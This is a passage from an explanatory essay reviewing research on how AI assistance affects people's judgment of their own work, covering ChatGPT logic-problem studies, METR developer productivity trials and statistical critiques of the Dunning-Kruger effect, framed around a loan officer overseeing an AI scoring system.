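The bonus did not make people judge their own work more realistically. However, it was only £0.50 (everyone received it in the end), so a loan officer whose job is at stake might take more care.

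People who worked without AI overestimated their scores by just as much as those who used ChatGPT and were just as poor at spotting their wrong answers, which changes how one should read the whole paper. ChatGPT raised real and estimated scores by about the same amount. HIIT, a Finnish computing institute, headlined its news item on the research *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which claims more than the second study supports. The comparison isn't perfect, since the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people in the group without AI and only five of the 250 in the other, mostly for finishing too fast. But these exclusions would have to distort the results a lot to hide a real difference in overestimation.

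People who used AI were more confident in their individual answers. ChatGPT users were more confident in their wrong answers (82.6) than people working alone were in their right ones (77.6). They made fewer mistakes but were less likely to suspect them. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* reports that students with open access to ChatGPT were also more confident in their final decisions than students who worked alone, by 7.7 points. In the same experiment, students who more accurately judged how much they relied on the AI also accepted less of its wrong advice (a correlation of −0.44).

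### The missing Dunning-Kruger pattern

In the Dunning-Kruger pattern, low scorers overestimate themselves most, while high scorers overestimate themselves only slightly or underestimate themselves. Some researchers consider the pattern largely a statistical artefact. The ChatGPT users in the first study appear to fit it well, as the 110 lowest scorers overestimated by about 4.5 points and the 22 highest by 1.7. Such raw comparisons can mislead, so Fernandes and colleagues fitted a model that separates two quantities.

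The model has two quantities. *Bias* is a shift that applies to everyone in a group, and *noise* is how little information people have about their own skill. When noise is 1, everyone's estimate moves by the same amount on the model's skill scale. Above 1, the estimates bunch towards the middle, and the Dunning-Kruger pattern appears. Estimated noise was 1.78 for the earlier sample without AI and 1.01 for the ChatGPT users. In the second study, the corresponding values were 1.53 and 1.13.

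With the first study's values in the model, someone who solves 5 of the 20 problems without AI would guess about 8, and someone who solves 15 would guess about 14. With ChatGPT, the weaker person would still guess about 8, but the stronger one would guess about 17. So the pattern disappeared because the stronger users went from underestimating themselves to overestimating themselves like everyone else, not because the weaker users became more realistic.

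The 95% interval for noise in the second study's ChatGPT group runs from 0.93 to 1.36, so the pattern may have weakened rather than disappeared. Scores with ChatGPT were also closer together, which left fewer very low scorers who could show the pattern. Fernandes and colleagues concede that AI may have made people about equally skilled without making any of them better at judging their own performance. An employer therefore can't assume that only the weakest AI users overrate their work.

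### Higher self-rated literacy, less accurate estimates

After working on the problems, people in the first study and the ChatGPT users in the second rated their own AI literacy on the SNAIL scale. Those who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their scores more, with correlations of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. Higher ratings on each of the scale's three parts went with higher average confidence, but none was clearly related to the number of problems solved. In the second study, people who rated their technical understanding higher were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (a correlation of −0.21).

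The data don't fully support what Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told HIIT, that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation, and it can't show that literacy causes overconfidence. Nobody tested what the participants knew about AI, and a habit of choosing high numbers may explain part of the link. Participants also rated their AI skills after the task, so those who believed they had solved 18 problems with ChatGPT may have rated themselves higher as a result. It is safer to conclude that a high self-rating did not indicate better work and, if anything, weakly indicated that the person had overestimated their performance.

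People's estimates of their scores on the task they had just finished correlated with their real scores at 0.32 and 0.34. These correlations are modest, but well above Verí's pooled 0.055 for general self-ratings of AI knowledge. An employer who has to rely on someone's word will learn more by asking how they did on a finished task than by asking about their AI skills in general.

### How far a 2024 result still holds

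Both studies used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which got roughly two-thirds of the problems right. Current models are far stronger at short logic problems. If a model solved 19 of the 20, and people copied its answers but still guessed that they had 17 right, they would underestimate their scores. The four-point gap is specific to that model and test, so employers shouldn't assume it applies to their staff today.

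The other error may last longer, because a better model makes fewer mistakes and so gives its users less practice at noticing them. Its remaining mistakes may also be on problems where the users' own reasoning helps least. This is a guess, since the two studies used only one model.

Working with AI does not always leave people overconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fraction arithmetic, most of them with an AI assistant, and then take a test without it. On average, people slightly underestimated their test scores. Their AUCs were about 0.70 to 0.75 and did not differ between those who had practised with the assistant and those who had not. The result suggests that the task matters a good deal. It doesn't contradict Fernandes and colleagues, because fractions are familiar and easy to check, and these people were judging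 answers they had worked out alone.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Fernandes and colleagues studied volunteers on an unfamiliar test, but experienced professionals can also misjudge how AI affects their normal work. The best-known example comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI on each task. When allowed to use AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and the Claude models of early 2025.

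Before the study, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts also wrongly predicted a saving, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The same developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down overall. This is a real instance of the loan officer's error in the example above, though it concerns hours instead of right and wrong answers.

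The developers could easily misjudge how AI affected their speed, because none of them did the same task both with and without it. Each had to compare the time a task took with a guess at how long it would have taken without AI. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have assumed that easier work was also faster. Becker and colleagues considered whether developers were accepting slower work because it was easier, and found the evidence unclear.

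METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, did not find the slowdown seen in the first. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), an update published that February, reports that tasks with AI took 18% less time among ten developers from the first trial and 4% less among 47 new ones. Both intervals included zero, running from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

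METR (2026) does not trust these numbers, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks for which AI probably saved the most time, and METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have deterred more people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

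METR then surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, about how much AI had changed their work, and reported the results in May 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. For the value of what they produced, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the question's wording. Value may grow less than speed if people spend the saved time on unimportant extras.

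These self-reports weren't paired with measurements, so they can't show whether people have become better at judging the effect of AI. There is also some reason to doubt them. METR's own staff, who know the earlier trial well, reported the smallest gains in value of any group, although METR notes that they may be overcorrecting or may do different work. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could inspect the public output of two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating. The sample is also skewed, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

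Recent evidence suggests that AI can speed up work today, which is a separate question from how well people judge their own work. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using a newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared the two models with each other, not with working without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company as a whole was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

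None of this shows that the developers of early 2025, or anyone else, judged their own speed accurately. A programmer who works one and a half times as fast with AI may believe she works three times as fast, in which case she is right that AI helps but overestimates her speed by a factor of two.

### Output, understanding, calibration and self-assessment

In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Christopher Koch (2026), an independent researcher (not the Koch who worked on the MAILS scale), argues that it is too crude to say that AI amplifies the Dunning-Kruger effect, a popular summary of such findings. He reasons that when a novice writes an essay without AI, both the writer and the reader can judge the writer's skill from it, but with AI, a novice can hand in an essay that reads like an expert's. Koch therefore proposes separately tracking four things that used to move more or less together: the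 output a person produces, what the person understands, how well their confidence matches their success, and how able they think they are.

In his model, AI raises people's output much more than their understanding, and they revise their opinion of themselves based on the output, so their calibration stagnates or gets worse. He expects a smaller effect in people who have an independent check on their skill, such as expertise or outside feedback.

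The best-supported finding is that AI can improve people's output without improving their understanding. Koch cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students, in which a plain GPT-4 tutor raised performance in practice sessions by 48%, but the same students did 17% worse than a control group when they later worked without it. A second tutor with safeguards for learning largely avoided this harm. Maier and colleagues add that the students with unrestricted AI did not notice their decline. They also mention a case closer to professional oversight, in which experienced endoscopists who had worked with AI for months found fewer adenomas, a type of growth in the bowel, when they examined patients without it. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that handing thinking over to AI can hinder learning and let skills decay, depending on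 how people use it.

The claim about calibration is much weaker. Koch calls the work by Fernandes and colleagues the most direct test, and uses its rounded figures of a three-point gain and a four-point overestimate to illustrate a widening gap. But in the second study, the gap was the same size with and without AI. This doesn't refute the model, which allows calibration either to fall or to stay the same, but a prediction that allows both outcomes is weak. Fernandes and colleagues also didn't measure what people understood, so no study Koch reviews tests all four parts together. Koch acknowledges that the evidence is narrow and comes mostly from logic problems, maths tutoring and surveys of office workers.

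His scheme is still useful for deciding what a piece of evidence about a person shows. Suppose the loan officer's decisions have become more accurate since she began using the scoring system. That improvement is in her output, and much of it may be due to the system. She would show understanding if she could decide a file without the score, or explain why a particular score is wrong. Her twelve years of experience count for less here if she has spent the last two agreeing with the system's scores.

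### From users to overseers

Nearly all these people judged work they had done with AI and regarded as their own, whereas an overseer judges the system's work and needs to know how often that work is wrong and how often she would notice.

The two positions can be close in practice. In the first ChatGPT study, 59% of people described relying heavily on the chatbot, so their confidence in an answer was largely confidence in ChatGPT. Fernandes and colleagues also asked how many of the 20 problems ChatGPT would solve on its own. After the task, people's average estimate was 17.7, but the true figure was 13.65. A few people must have entered numbers above 20, but the groups whose answers look free of such entries gave nearly the same average. People overrated the system by about four points, much as they overrated themselves, and they rated it more highly after seeing its answers to all 20 problems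 than they had before. Nobody had told them which answers were wrong, and seeing the answers without that information apparently did nothing to correct their opinion of the system.

Other research on judging AI is also discouraging. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* reports that people attribute more confidence to an AI than to an equally accurate human. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, people who made judgments with guidance from an AI had only slight insight into which of their judgments were right. On a measure where zero means no insight, they scored 0.13, and people with human guidance scored 0.09. If the judgments were hard, though, anyone may have had little basis for telling which ones they got right.

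When faults are rare, they are hard to find for someone with a weak ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose the bank's system gets 20 of 1,000 applications wrong, and the loan officer's confidence separates right outputs from wrong ones only as well as the ChatGPT users' confidence did, with an AUC of 0.62. If her confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs, rechecking the 200 outputs she trusts least would find about seven of the 20 errors, compared with four if she rechecked 200 at random.

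She may well do better than that, because she knows what a normal salary looks like and has the payslip in the file, whereas the volunteers had no training in the problems they were solving and nothing to check an answer against. She may also do worse if she has a queue of applicants and the system has been right all morning. The studies of users don't show which is more likely, and the developers' mistake about speed provides little direct evidence about spotting errors.

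Like the developers, the overseer cannot make the comparison she would need to judge her own work. The developers never saw the same task done without AI. The overseer sees the mistakes she catches but usually not the ones she misses, because a wrongly refused applicant may go to another bank and a bad loan may take years to fail. She may sincerely believe that she catches nearly all of the system's mistakes without knowing how many it made.

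## How regression to the mean can look like overconfidence

If weak overseers overrate themselves most, the bank might hope to correct for this by discounting the self-ratings of people it suspects of being weak and trusting the rest. *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) did much to popularize the idea that the unskilled are the most overconfident. It reported that students with the lowest test scores thought they were better than average. Other researchers have found the same pattern many times, but it is much less certain that the pattern arises because unskilled people are worse at judging themselves. A weak correlation between self-ratings and scores produces nearly the same result even if everyone judges themselves equally badly.

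### Four studies of Cornell students

Kruger and Dunning ran four studies with undergraduates at Cornell University. In the first, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were and were scored on how closely their ratings followed those of professional comedians. In the other three, 45 students attempted 20 logic problems from a guide to the Law School Admission Test, 84 answered 20 questions on English grammar, and 140 tried ten logic puzzles with cards. All of them rated their ability on a percentile scale, where 50 means average and 99 means the top.

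The researchers sorted the students into quarters by test score, and plotted each quarter's average actual percentile next to the average percentile its members had claimed. In the resulting graph, the line for actual scores climbs steeply from left to right, while the line for self-ratings is nearly flat and stays above 50. The figures for the two outer quarters in the last three studies are:

| | Bottom quarter, actual | Bottom quarter, claimed | Top quarter, actual | Top quarter, claimed |
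|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic problems | 12 | 68 | 86 | 74 |
| Grammar | 10 | 67 | 89 | 72 |
| Card puzzles | 13 | 55 | 90 | 76 |

The lowest scorers also misjudged how many answers they had got right. In the grammar study, they thought they had 12.9 right out of 20 but had 9.2.

Kruger and Dunning explain this as a "dual burden". Spotting an ungrammatical sentence takes the same knowledge as writing a grammatical one, so people without that knowledge make mistakes and can't notice them. They say the best students were modest for a different reason, which is that they knew roughly how they had done but assumed their classmates had done just as well. The dual burden is not meant to cover every skill. A golfer who hits the ball onto the bonnet of a parked car knows the shot was bad, and people who speak no Slovenian don't imagine they can translate Slovenian proverbs.

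Two follow-up experiments tested the explanation more directly. A few weeks after the grammar test, the top and bottom quarters each graded five classmates' answers. The top students' grades correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, and the bottom students' at 0.37. After seeing their classmates' work, the top students raised their estimates of their own rank, but the bottom students did not lower theirs. Overseers also judge work that someone or something else has produced, so the grading result suggests that an officer who decides loan files badly herself will also judge the system's decisions poorly.

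The other experiment used the card puzzles. A typical puzzle showed the cards A, 7, B and 4 and the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. Students had to say which cards they would turn over to test the rule. The right answer is A and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule, but many people choose A and 7. The bottom quarter solved an average of 0.3 puzzles out of ten and thought they had solved 5.5. Kruger and Dunning then gave a random half of all the students ten minutes of training in how to solve the puzzles. Bottom-quarter students who were trained lowered their estimates from 5.3 to 1.0, while those who weren't trained raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

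So people who learn how to do a task can recognise their earlier mistakes, which is good evidence that skill helps with self-judgment. It is weaker evidence about the graph, because these puzzles, unlike most tests, have a particular wrong answer that feels right. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the flat line in the other studies came from a lack of insight.

### How a weak correlation produces the graph

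Regression to the mean occurs when two measures are imperfectly correlated: people with extreme scores on one tend to have less extreme scores on the other. Very tall parents, for example, tend to have children who are tall, but not as tall as they are. The same happens with test scores and self-ratings.

To see how, put both in standard units by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation. A score of 0 is then average, and −1 is one standard deviation below average. If the relation between the two measures is a straight line with correlation *r*, people with test score *x* have an average self-rating of *r* × *x*. The gap between their self-rating and their score is therefore:

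gap = *rx* − *x* = (*r* − 1)*x*

Since *r* is less than 1, *r* − 1 is negative, so people with below-average scores (negative *x*) have a positive gap and seem to overrate themselves, while people with above-average scores seem to underrate themselves. If everyone in the group also overrates themselves by the same amount *b*, the gap becomes (*r* − 1)*x* + *b*.

Suppose *r* is 0.3 and the scores follow a bell curve. The bottom quarter then averages −1.27 on the test and 0.3 × −1.27 = −0.38 in self-rating, a gap of +0.89. The last column adds a general overestimate of 0.4 for everyone:

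| Quarter by test score | Average test score | Average self-rating | Gap | Gap with a general overestimate of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | −1.27 | −0.38 | +0.89 | +1.29 |
| Second | −0.32 | −0.10 | +0.23 | +0.63 |
| Third | +0.32 | +0.10 | −0.23 | +0.17 |
| Top | +1.27 | +0.38 | −0.89 | −0.49 |

The last column shows the Dunning-Kruger pattern, with a large overestimate among the lowest performers and a smaller underestimate among the highest. Yet the calculation uses the same *r* and *b* for everyone, so the pattern doesn't depend on unskilled people being worse at judging their own ability.

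The pattern also depends on whether the researcher sorts people by test score or by self-rating. When these same people are sorted by self-rating, the lowest quarter averages −1.27 in self-rating but only −0.38 on the test. Without a general overestimate, that quarter has underrated itself, so the same data could support a paper about people who are more able than they think.

Even random self-ratings can make low scorers look overconfident and high scorers look underconfident. If students write down percentiles at random, those in every quarter of the score ranking will claim 50 on average, but the actual percentile averages 12.5 in the bottom quarter and 87.5 in the top. The bottom quarter therefore seems to overrate itself by 37.5 points, and the top quarter to underrate itself by the same amount. Gelman (2021), in *Can the "Dunning-Kruger effect" be explained as a misunderstanding of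 regression*, notes that Nuhfer and colleagues published simulations of this kind in 2016 and 2017, and that Ackerman and colleagues had done something similar in 2002.

If the random numbers averaged 62 instead of 50, the bottom quarter would be at about the 12th percentile and claim the 62nd, which matches Kruger and Dunning's headline result across their four studies. But the top quarter would also claim the 62nd, whereas the real top quarters rated their ability between the 72nd and 76th. So the students knew a little about their own skill. In the logic study, the correlations between self-ratings and scores were between 0.05 and 0.19.

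### Why the two ends of the graph differ

Kruger and Dunning had anticipated this objection. They accepted that regression virtually guarantees some overestimation at the bottom, but argued that regression alone should produce equally large errors at both ends. In their data, the bottom quarter's error was nearly four times the top quarter's.

A general overestimate can account for that difference. In the example above, a *b* of about 0.53 would make the error at the bottom four times the error at the top. Kruger and Dunning's published averages allow a rough check. In the grammar study, students rated their ability at the 71st percentile on average, 21 points too high. After subtracting 21 points from everyone's rating, the bottom quarter is 36 points too high and the top quarter 38 points too low. Subtracting the average overestimate in the card-puzzle study leaves errors of 28 points at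 both ends. In the logic study, it leaves 40 points at the bottom and 28 at the top, but those quarters contained only 11 and 13 students. In the two larger studies, most or all of the asymmetry disappears.

In 2002, Krueger and Mueller attributed the pattern to regression combined with a "better-than-average" effect, people's general tendency to rate themselves above the middle, according to the summary in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021). Kruger and Dunning replied the same year that they had reanalysed their original data and regression did not adequately explain the results. (Justin Kruger and Joachim Krueger are different people.)

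The limits of the scale can add to the pattern. Someone who solves none of ten puzzles cannot underestimate their score, and someone who solves all ten cannot overestimate it. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) bases its account on these limits. The problem is severe in the card-puzzle study, where the bottom quarter averaged 0.3 out of ten and everyone in the top quarter had a perfect score.

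### Bad luck in the test score

So far the example has treated test scores as exact, but they also depend on luck. Suppose a loan officer knows that she judges 70% of a certain kind of case correctly, and she takes a test of 20 such cases. She predicts that she will get 14 right. About one time in nine, she will get 11 or fewer through bad luck alone. The examiner would then record that she overestimated her score by at least three, although her opinion of her skill was accurate.

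The same error can appear in a whole group. If a test has a reliability of 0.7, people in the bottom quarter score 1.27 standard deviations below the mean on average, but their true level averages only 0.7 × 1.27 = 0.89 below it. Even if they all knew their true level exactly, they would seem to overrate themselves by 0.38 standard deviations.

Kruger and Dunning's method is vulnerable to this because they used the same score to sort students into quarters and to judge their self-ratings, which critics call double-dipping. If bad luck takes three points off the loan officer's score, it adds three points to her apparent overestimate and may also push her into the bottom quarter. Luck therefore links low scores to overestimation, whatever she believes about herself.

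A researcher can remove this link by splitting a longer test in two. With 40 questions, for example, the researcher can use the odd-numbered ones to sort people into quarters and the even-numbered ones to get the score to compare with the self-rating. People who had bad luck on the odd-numbered questions will, on average, have ordinary luck on the even-numbered ones. A second test or an earlier grade can also be used in place of one of the halves.

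This correction usually weakens the pattern without removing it. Feld and colleagues (2017) asked economics students to estimate their exam results but sorted them by their grades in previous courses. Dunning (2022) reports in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* that the pattern was somewhat weaker but "survived quite well". In *Why the unskilled are unaware*, Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008), including Kruger and Dunning, instead corrected statistically for unreliable tests. They concluded from several studies, some in real-world settings, that a lack of insight was still the best explanation.

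The pattern's surviving the correction isn't enough to justify that conclusion. Correcting for luck in the test removes one source of regression, but the gap (*r* − 1)*x* remains as long as self-ratings predict skill imperfectly. Even with a perfectly reliable test, a group whose members were all equally poor at judging themselves would show the Dunning-Kruger pattern.

### A test of the dual burden with separate puzzles

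In *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), McIntosh, Moore and colleagues combined separate tests with a direct measure of insight. They registered their plan before collecting data and tested 151 people, most of them students or alumni of the University of Edinburgh. To measure skill, they had each person solve 48 puzzles by choosing which of two shapes completed a grid. Participants then solved 90 more, rating their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4, and finally estimated their rank and score.

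The Dunning-Kruger pattern was still there. Skill on the first set of puzzles correlated at −0.57 with how far people overestimated their rank on the second set, and at −0.43 with how far they overestimated their score. But the usual asymmetry was reversed for score estimates, with the best performers underestimating themselves by more than the worst performers overestimated themselves. On a scale where 0 meant guessing and 100 meant perfect, people estimated 62.4 on average and scored 77.5. The formula predicts the reversal when the general error *b* is negative, while the dual burden gives no reason to expect it.

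The confidence ratings are better evidence of insight than a single estimate at the end. Weaker performers were clearly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, an ability that correlated with performance at 0.66. McIntosh and colleagues argue that this is almost unavoidable, since a person who can't work out a puzzle has little information about whether their answer is right. They also measured how fully people used the information they had, and by that measure weak performers did no worse than strong ones (correlation −0.13, interval including zero).

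Weak performers were also less confident than strong ones. The weakest rated their confidence at about 2.3 out of 4 on average, roughly the same as the best performers did when they were wrong. McIntosh and colleagues call this level appropriate. A defender of the dual burden could object that people who score barely above chance should give ratings close to 1, and that the best performers may have been overconfident about their wrong answers too.

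The researchers also estimated how much of the pattern came from differences in performance and how much from differences in insight. Nearly all of it came from performance, and differences in insight slightly reduced it. This analysis is less decisive than it looks, because performance was bound to have a large influence on overestimation, which is a person's estimate minus their performance. The finding that weak performers used their information as fully as strong ones did is better evidence against the dual burden. But it comes from a well-educated sample and only one kind of puzzle, so the phrase "empirical refutation" in the paper's subtitle is too strong.

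The general error also seems to depend on what people are asked. PsyPost's *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* describes a study in which Hall and Smith asked students how much they knew about politics in general, instead of how they had done on a test. Students with little knowledge mostly admitted it. Hall and Smith suggest that being asked about a test they have just taken prompts people to assume they beat the average, while being asked about a whole field makes them humbler.

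### Checks for unequal errors and for curvature

A researcher can also look for signs of poor insight that regression doesn't produce. *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (Gignac and Zajenkowski, 2020) proposes two ways to do this. Both begin with a straight line that predicts each person's self-rating from their test score.

The first check is for unequal errors. The researcher measures how far each person's self-rating lies from the line, above or below, and tests whether these distances are larger among low scorers. If unskilled people have less idea of their ability, their self-ratings should be more widely scattered. Regression to the mean flattens the line but doesn't widen the scatter at one end.

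The second test is for curvature. *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure, 2025) states the hypothesis that self-ratings should be more closely correlated with ability among more able people. If so, the line relating self-ratings to test scores should be flat among low scorers and steeper among high scorers. To test this, the researcher adds the square of the test score to the equation and checks whether it predicts self-ratings better.

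Gignac and Zajenkowski gave 929 people from the general community an intelligence test and asked them to rate their own intelligence. The scatter in self-ratings did not differ significantly between low and high scorers, and the relation between self-rated and measured intelligence was almost perfectly linear. People of low measured intelligence therefore seemed to judge themselves about as accurately as everyone else.

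Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objects to how Gignac and Zajenkowski converted people's self-ratings into IQ points. They used equal steps, but IQ scores follow a bell curve. Moving from the 50th percentile to the 59th adds about 3 IQ points, while moving from the 90th to the 99th adds about 16. Equal steps therefore compress the ends of the scale, where the check for unequal errors matters most. This makes the finding of equal errors less secure, though it doesn't show that the effect exists.

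The check for scatter can also miss overconfidence when all the unskilled people in a group overrate themselves by the same amount, because their self-ratings will be wrong but tightly clustered. A researcher therefore needs to check for curvature too, and a curve can be hard to detect when few people have very low scores. Gignac and Zajenkowski recommended combining the squared term with a method that fits the line separately over short stretches of the scale, so that it can bend wherever the data do. Gignac (2024), in *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, builds on that approach and concludes in the subtitle that the effect has a "negligible influence on a limited segment of the population". Research on creativity reached a similar conclusion, as the title of *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* (2024) indicates.

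### Models of how people estimate their own scores

Jansen and colleagues took a different approach and wrote down how a person might arrive at an estimate of their own score. In their model, people consider each answer, decide whether it was probably right, and combine those judgments with what they had expected of themselves beforehand. The important quantity is an error rate, ε, the chance that someone is mistaken about whether a given answer is right. Leaving aside lucky guesses, if a person has a chance *p* of answering correctly, the chance that they believe their answer is correct is:

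(1 − ε)*p* + ε(1 − *p*)

The first term covers right answers that they recognise as right, and the second covers wrong answers that they take to be right. With ε at 0.4, someone who gets 5 of 20 questions right will believe on average that 9 were right, and someone who gets 15 right will believe that 11 were. Both misjudge their own answers at the same rate, but the first looks overconfident and the second looks modest.

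Prior expectations have a similar effect. Even if ε is zero and people know exactly which of their answers were right, the model predicts that low scorers will overestimate their ability somewhat. A short test is limited evidence, so a sensible person who expected to do reasonably well will not abandon that expectation after one bad result.

The researchers then compared two versions of the model. In one, ε is the same for everybody. In the other, which represents the dual burden, ε falls as a person's score rises. The two versions differ most for very high and very low scores, so Jansen and colleagues needed far more people than earlier studies. They recruited online workers to repeat two of the 1999 studies, and analysed 3,515 people who took the grammar test and 3,543 who took the logic test. (The logic sample is the one that Fernandes and colleagues later used as their comparison group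 without AI.)

The dual-burden version fitted better in both studies. On a standard measure of fit that allows for its extra complexity, it led by 29 points in grammar and 49 in logic. A lead of ten points usually counts as very strong evidence. In grammar, the best-fitting error rate fell from 0.45 for someone with no right answers to 0.35 for someone with a perfect score. In logic, it fell from 0.50, which is no better than tossing a coin, to 0.35.

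These results are the best evidence that unskilled people have somewhat less insight, but the difference is small. Letting ε vary with skill reduced the model's squared prediction error by only about 1% in grammar and 1.6% in logic. When Jansen and colleagues plotted the results by quartile, as Kruger and Dunning had, the two versions of the model looked almost identical. According to the model, even the best scorers misjudged 35% of their own answers, so poor self-judgment was common at every level of skill. However, the researchers inferred these error rates from people's estimates of their total scores and did not ask about each answer.

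Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Study Report* for the website ClearerThinking, found that a simpler simulation could also typically reproduce the patterns in these studies. In the simulation, people placed themselves closer to the average than they really were and tended to rate themselves too high.

### The dispute between Dunning and his critics

In 2022, two of the Edinburgh researchers, McIntosh and Della Sala, called the pattern largely a statistical artefact in an article in *The Psychologist*. Dunning replied there, citing the studies that had avoided double-dipping or corrected for noise, and the better fit of the dual-burden model in Jansen and colleagues' data.

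In *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect* (2022), McIntosh and Della Sala accept that the pattern survives these corrections, but say this only shows how widespread regression is. They give the example of height and weight, which researchers can measure almost perfectly. The tallest people are still less extreme in weight than in height, because the two are imperfectly correlated. McIntosh and Della Sala also point out that the difference Jansen and colleagues found was small. Their interpretation of the graph is more convincing, because a regressive relation between skill and self-ratings does not show what causes it.

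Dunning also cites evidence that doesn't rely on the graph or on any correlation. In a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation, 36 failed the assessment, but only three of them realised it. After watching a video of their own performance, 17 did. These figures don't include how well the students who passed judged themselves. They therefore can't show that the failing students had less insight than the others, since the result would be the same if students generally assumed they had passed.

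Both Dunning and his critics McIntosh and Della Sala accept that someone who follows a wrong rule can be genuinely overconfident for psychological reasons. Dunning describes a question about £100 invested for 20 years at 5% interest, compounded every year. The right answer is £265, but some people add £5 a year and confidently answer £200. People with no rule are more aware that they don't know. Kruger and Dunning's card puzzles may be another example, since the wrong answer comes from a rule that seems obviously right.

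Dunning's last point is that low scorers misjudge themselves whatever the cause. Among more than 1,100 medical students on an obstetrics and gynaecology placement, those who got a D+ or lower on the final exam had expected a B− on average. Gelman similarly argues that even if regression explains the whole pattern, people with low ability still overestimate how well they will do. This is true of the part of the pattern that comes from poor self-knowledge. But some people score low because they were unlucky in the test, and they may have been right about their ability and would probably score higher next time.

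### Canadian adults and their own test results

*Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, November 2026), a paper mainly about Canada's AI strategy, includes an analysis that avoids subtracting scores from self-ratings. It uses an international survey that tests adults in literacy, numeracy and problem solving. After the test, 10,455 Canadian adults estimated what share of the questions they had answered correctly, choosing one of five bands from "20% or less" to "81–100%". About 69% chose one of the top two bands.

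Das and colleagues rejected an earlier financial-knowledge study's method of subtracting measured knowledge from self-rated knowledge, because the difference is automatically related to the measured score. They instead used an ordered logit, which estimates a person's chance of choosing each band from their measured skill. An increase of one standard deviation in skill multiplied the odds of choosing a higher band by about four (a log-odds increase of 1.38). If the five bands reflect a continuous level of confidence, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between confidence and skill. That is far higher than the correlations for AI literacy, though participants in their study were judging a test they had just taken.

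To find out who was overconfident, Das and colleagues compared each person's answer with what the model predicted for someone of the same skill. They counted as overconfident the tenth of people whose answers most exceeded the prediction. This definition set the share for the whole sample at about 10%, but the share could still vary with skill. When the researchers divided people into fifths by skill, it was between 9.8% and 10.7% in every fifth, so the overconfident were not concentrated among the unskilled. The share differed more by sex, at 12.1% of men and 8.3% of women. At equal skill, people with a bachelor's degree were also more likely to be overconfident than people with only upper secondary schooling.

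Because the model compares people with others of the same skill, it would not detect an error that they all shared. If every adult with weak numeracy overrated their score by the same amount, that overrating would be normal for their level, and the analysis would not count it as overconfidence. The flat shares therefore show that unusually high self-ratings are about equally common at every level of skill, much like Gignac and Zajenkowski's check for unequal errors. They don't show that low and high scorers are equally accurate on average. The survey's public data also lack right and wrong answers for individual questions, and many of the least skilled adults never reached the self-rating question, so the sample is small at the skill levels most relevant to the Dunning-Kruger claim.

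### What the critique means for judging an overseer

The critics have weakened the claim that unskilled people are especially blind to their faults, but they have not shown that self-ratings are accurate. Their statistical explanation works only because self-ratings are a poor guide to skill. If the correlation (*r*) between self-rated and measured skill were 1, the gap between the two would be zero for everyone, apart from any general overestimate. The weaker the correlation, the more that gap differs between low and high scorers.

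The correlation between self-rated and tested AI literacy is very weak. With Verí's pooled figure of 0.055, people in the bottom quarter of a test would average 1.27 standard deviations below the mean in knowledge but only 0.07 below it in self-rating. The top quarter would average the same distances above the mean. Plotted by quarter, these results would make a striking Dunning-Kruger graph, and a bank that had only the self-ratings could hardly tell the two groups apart.

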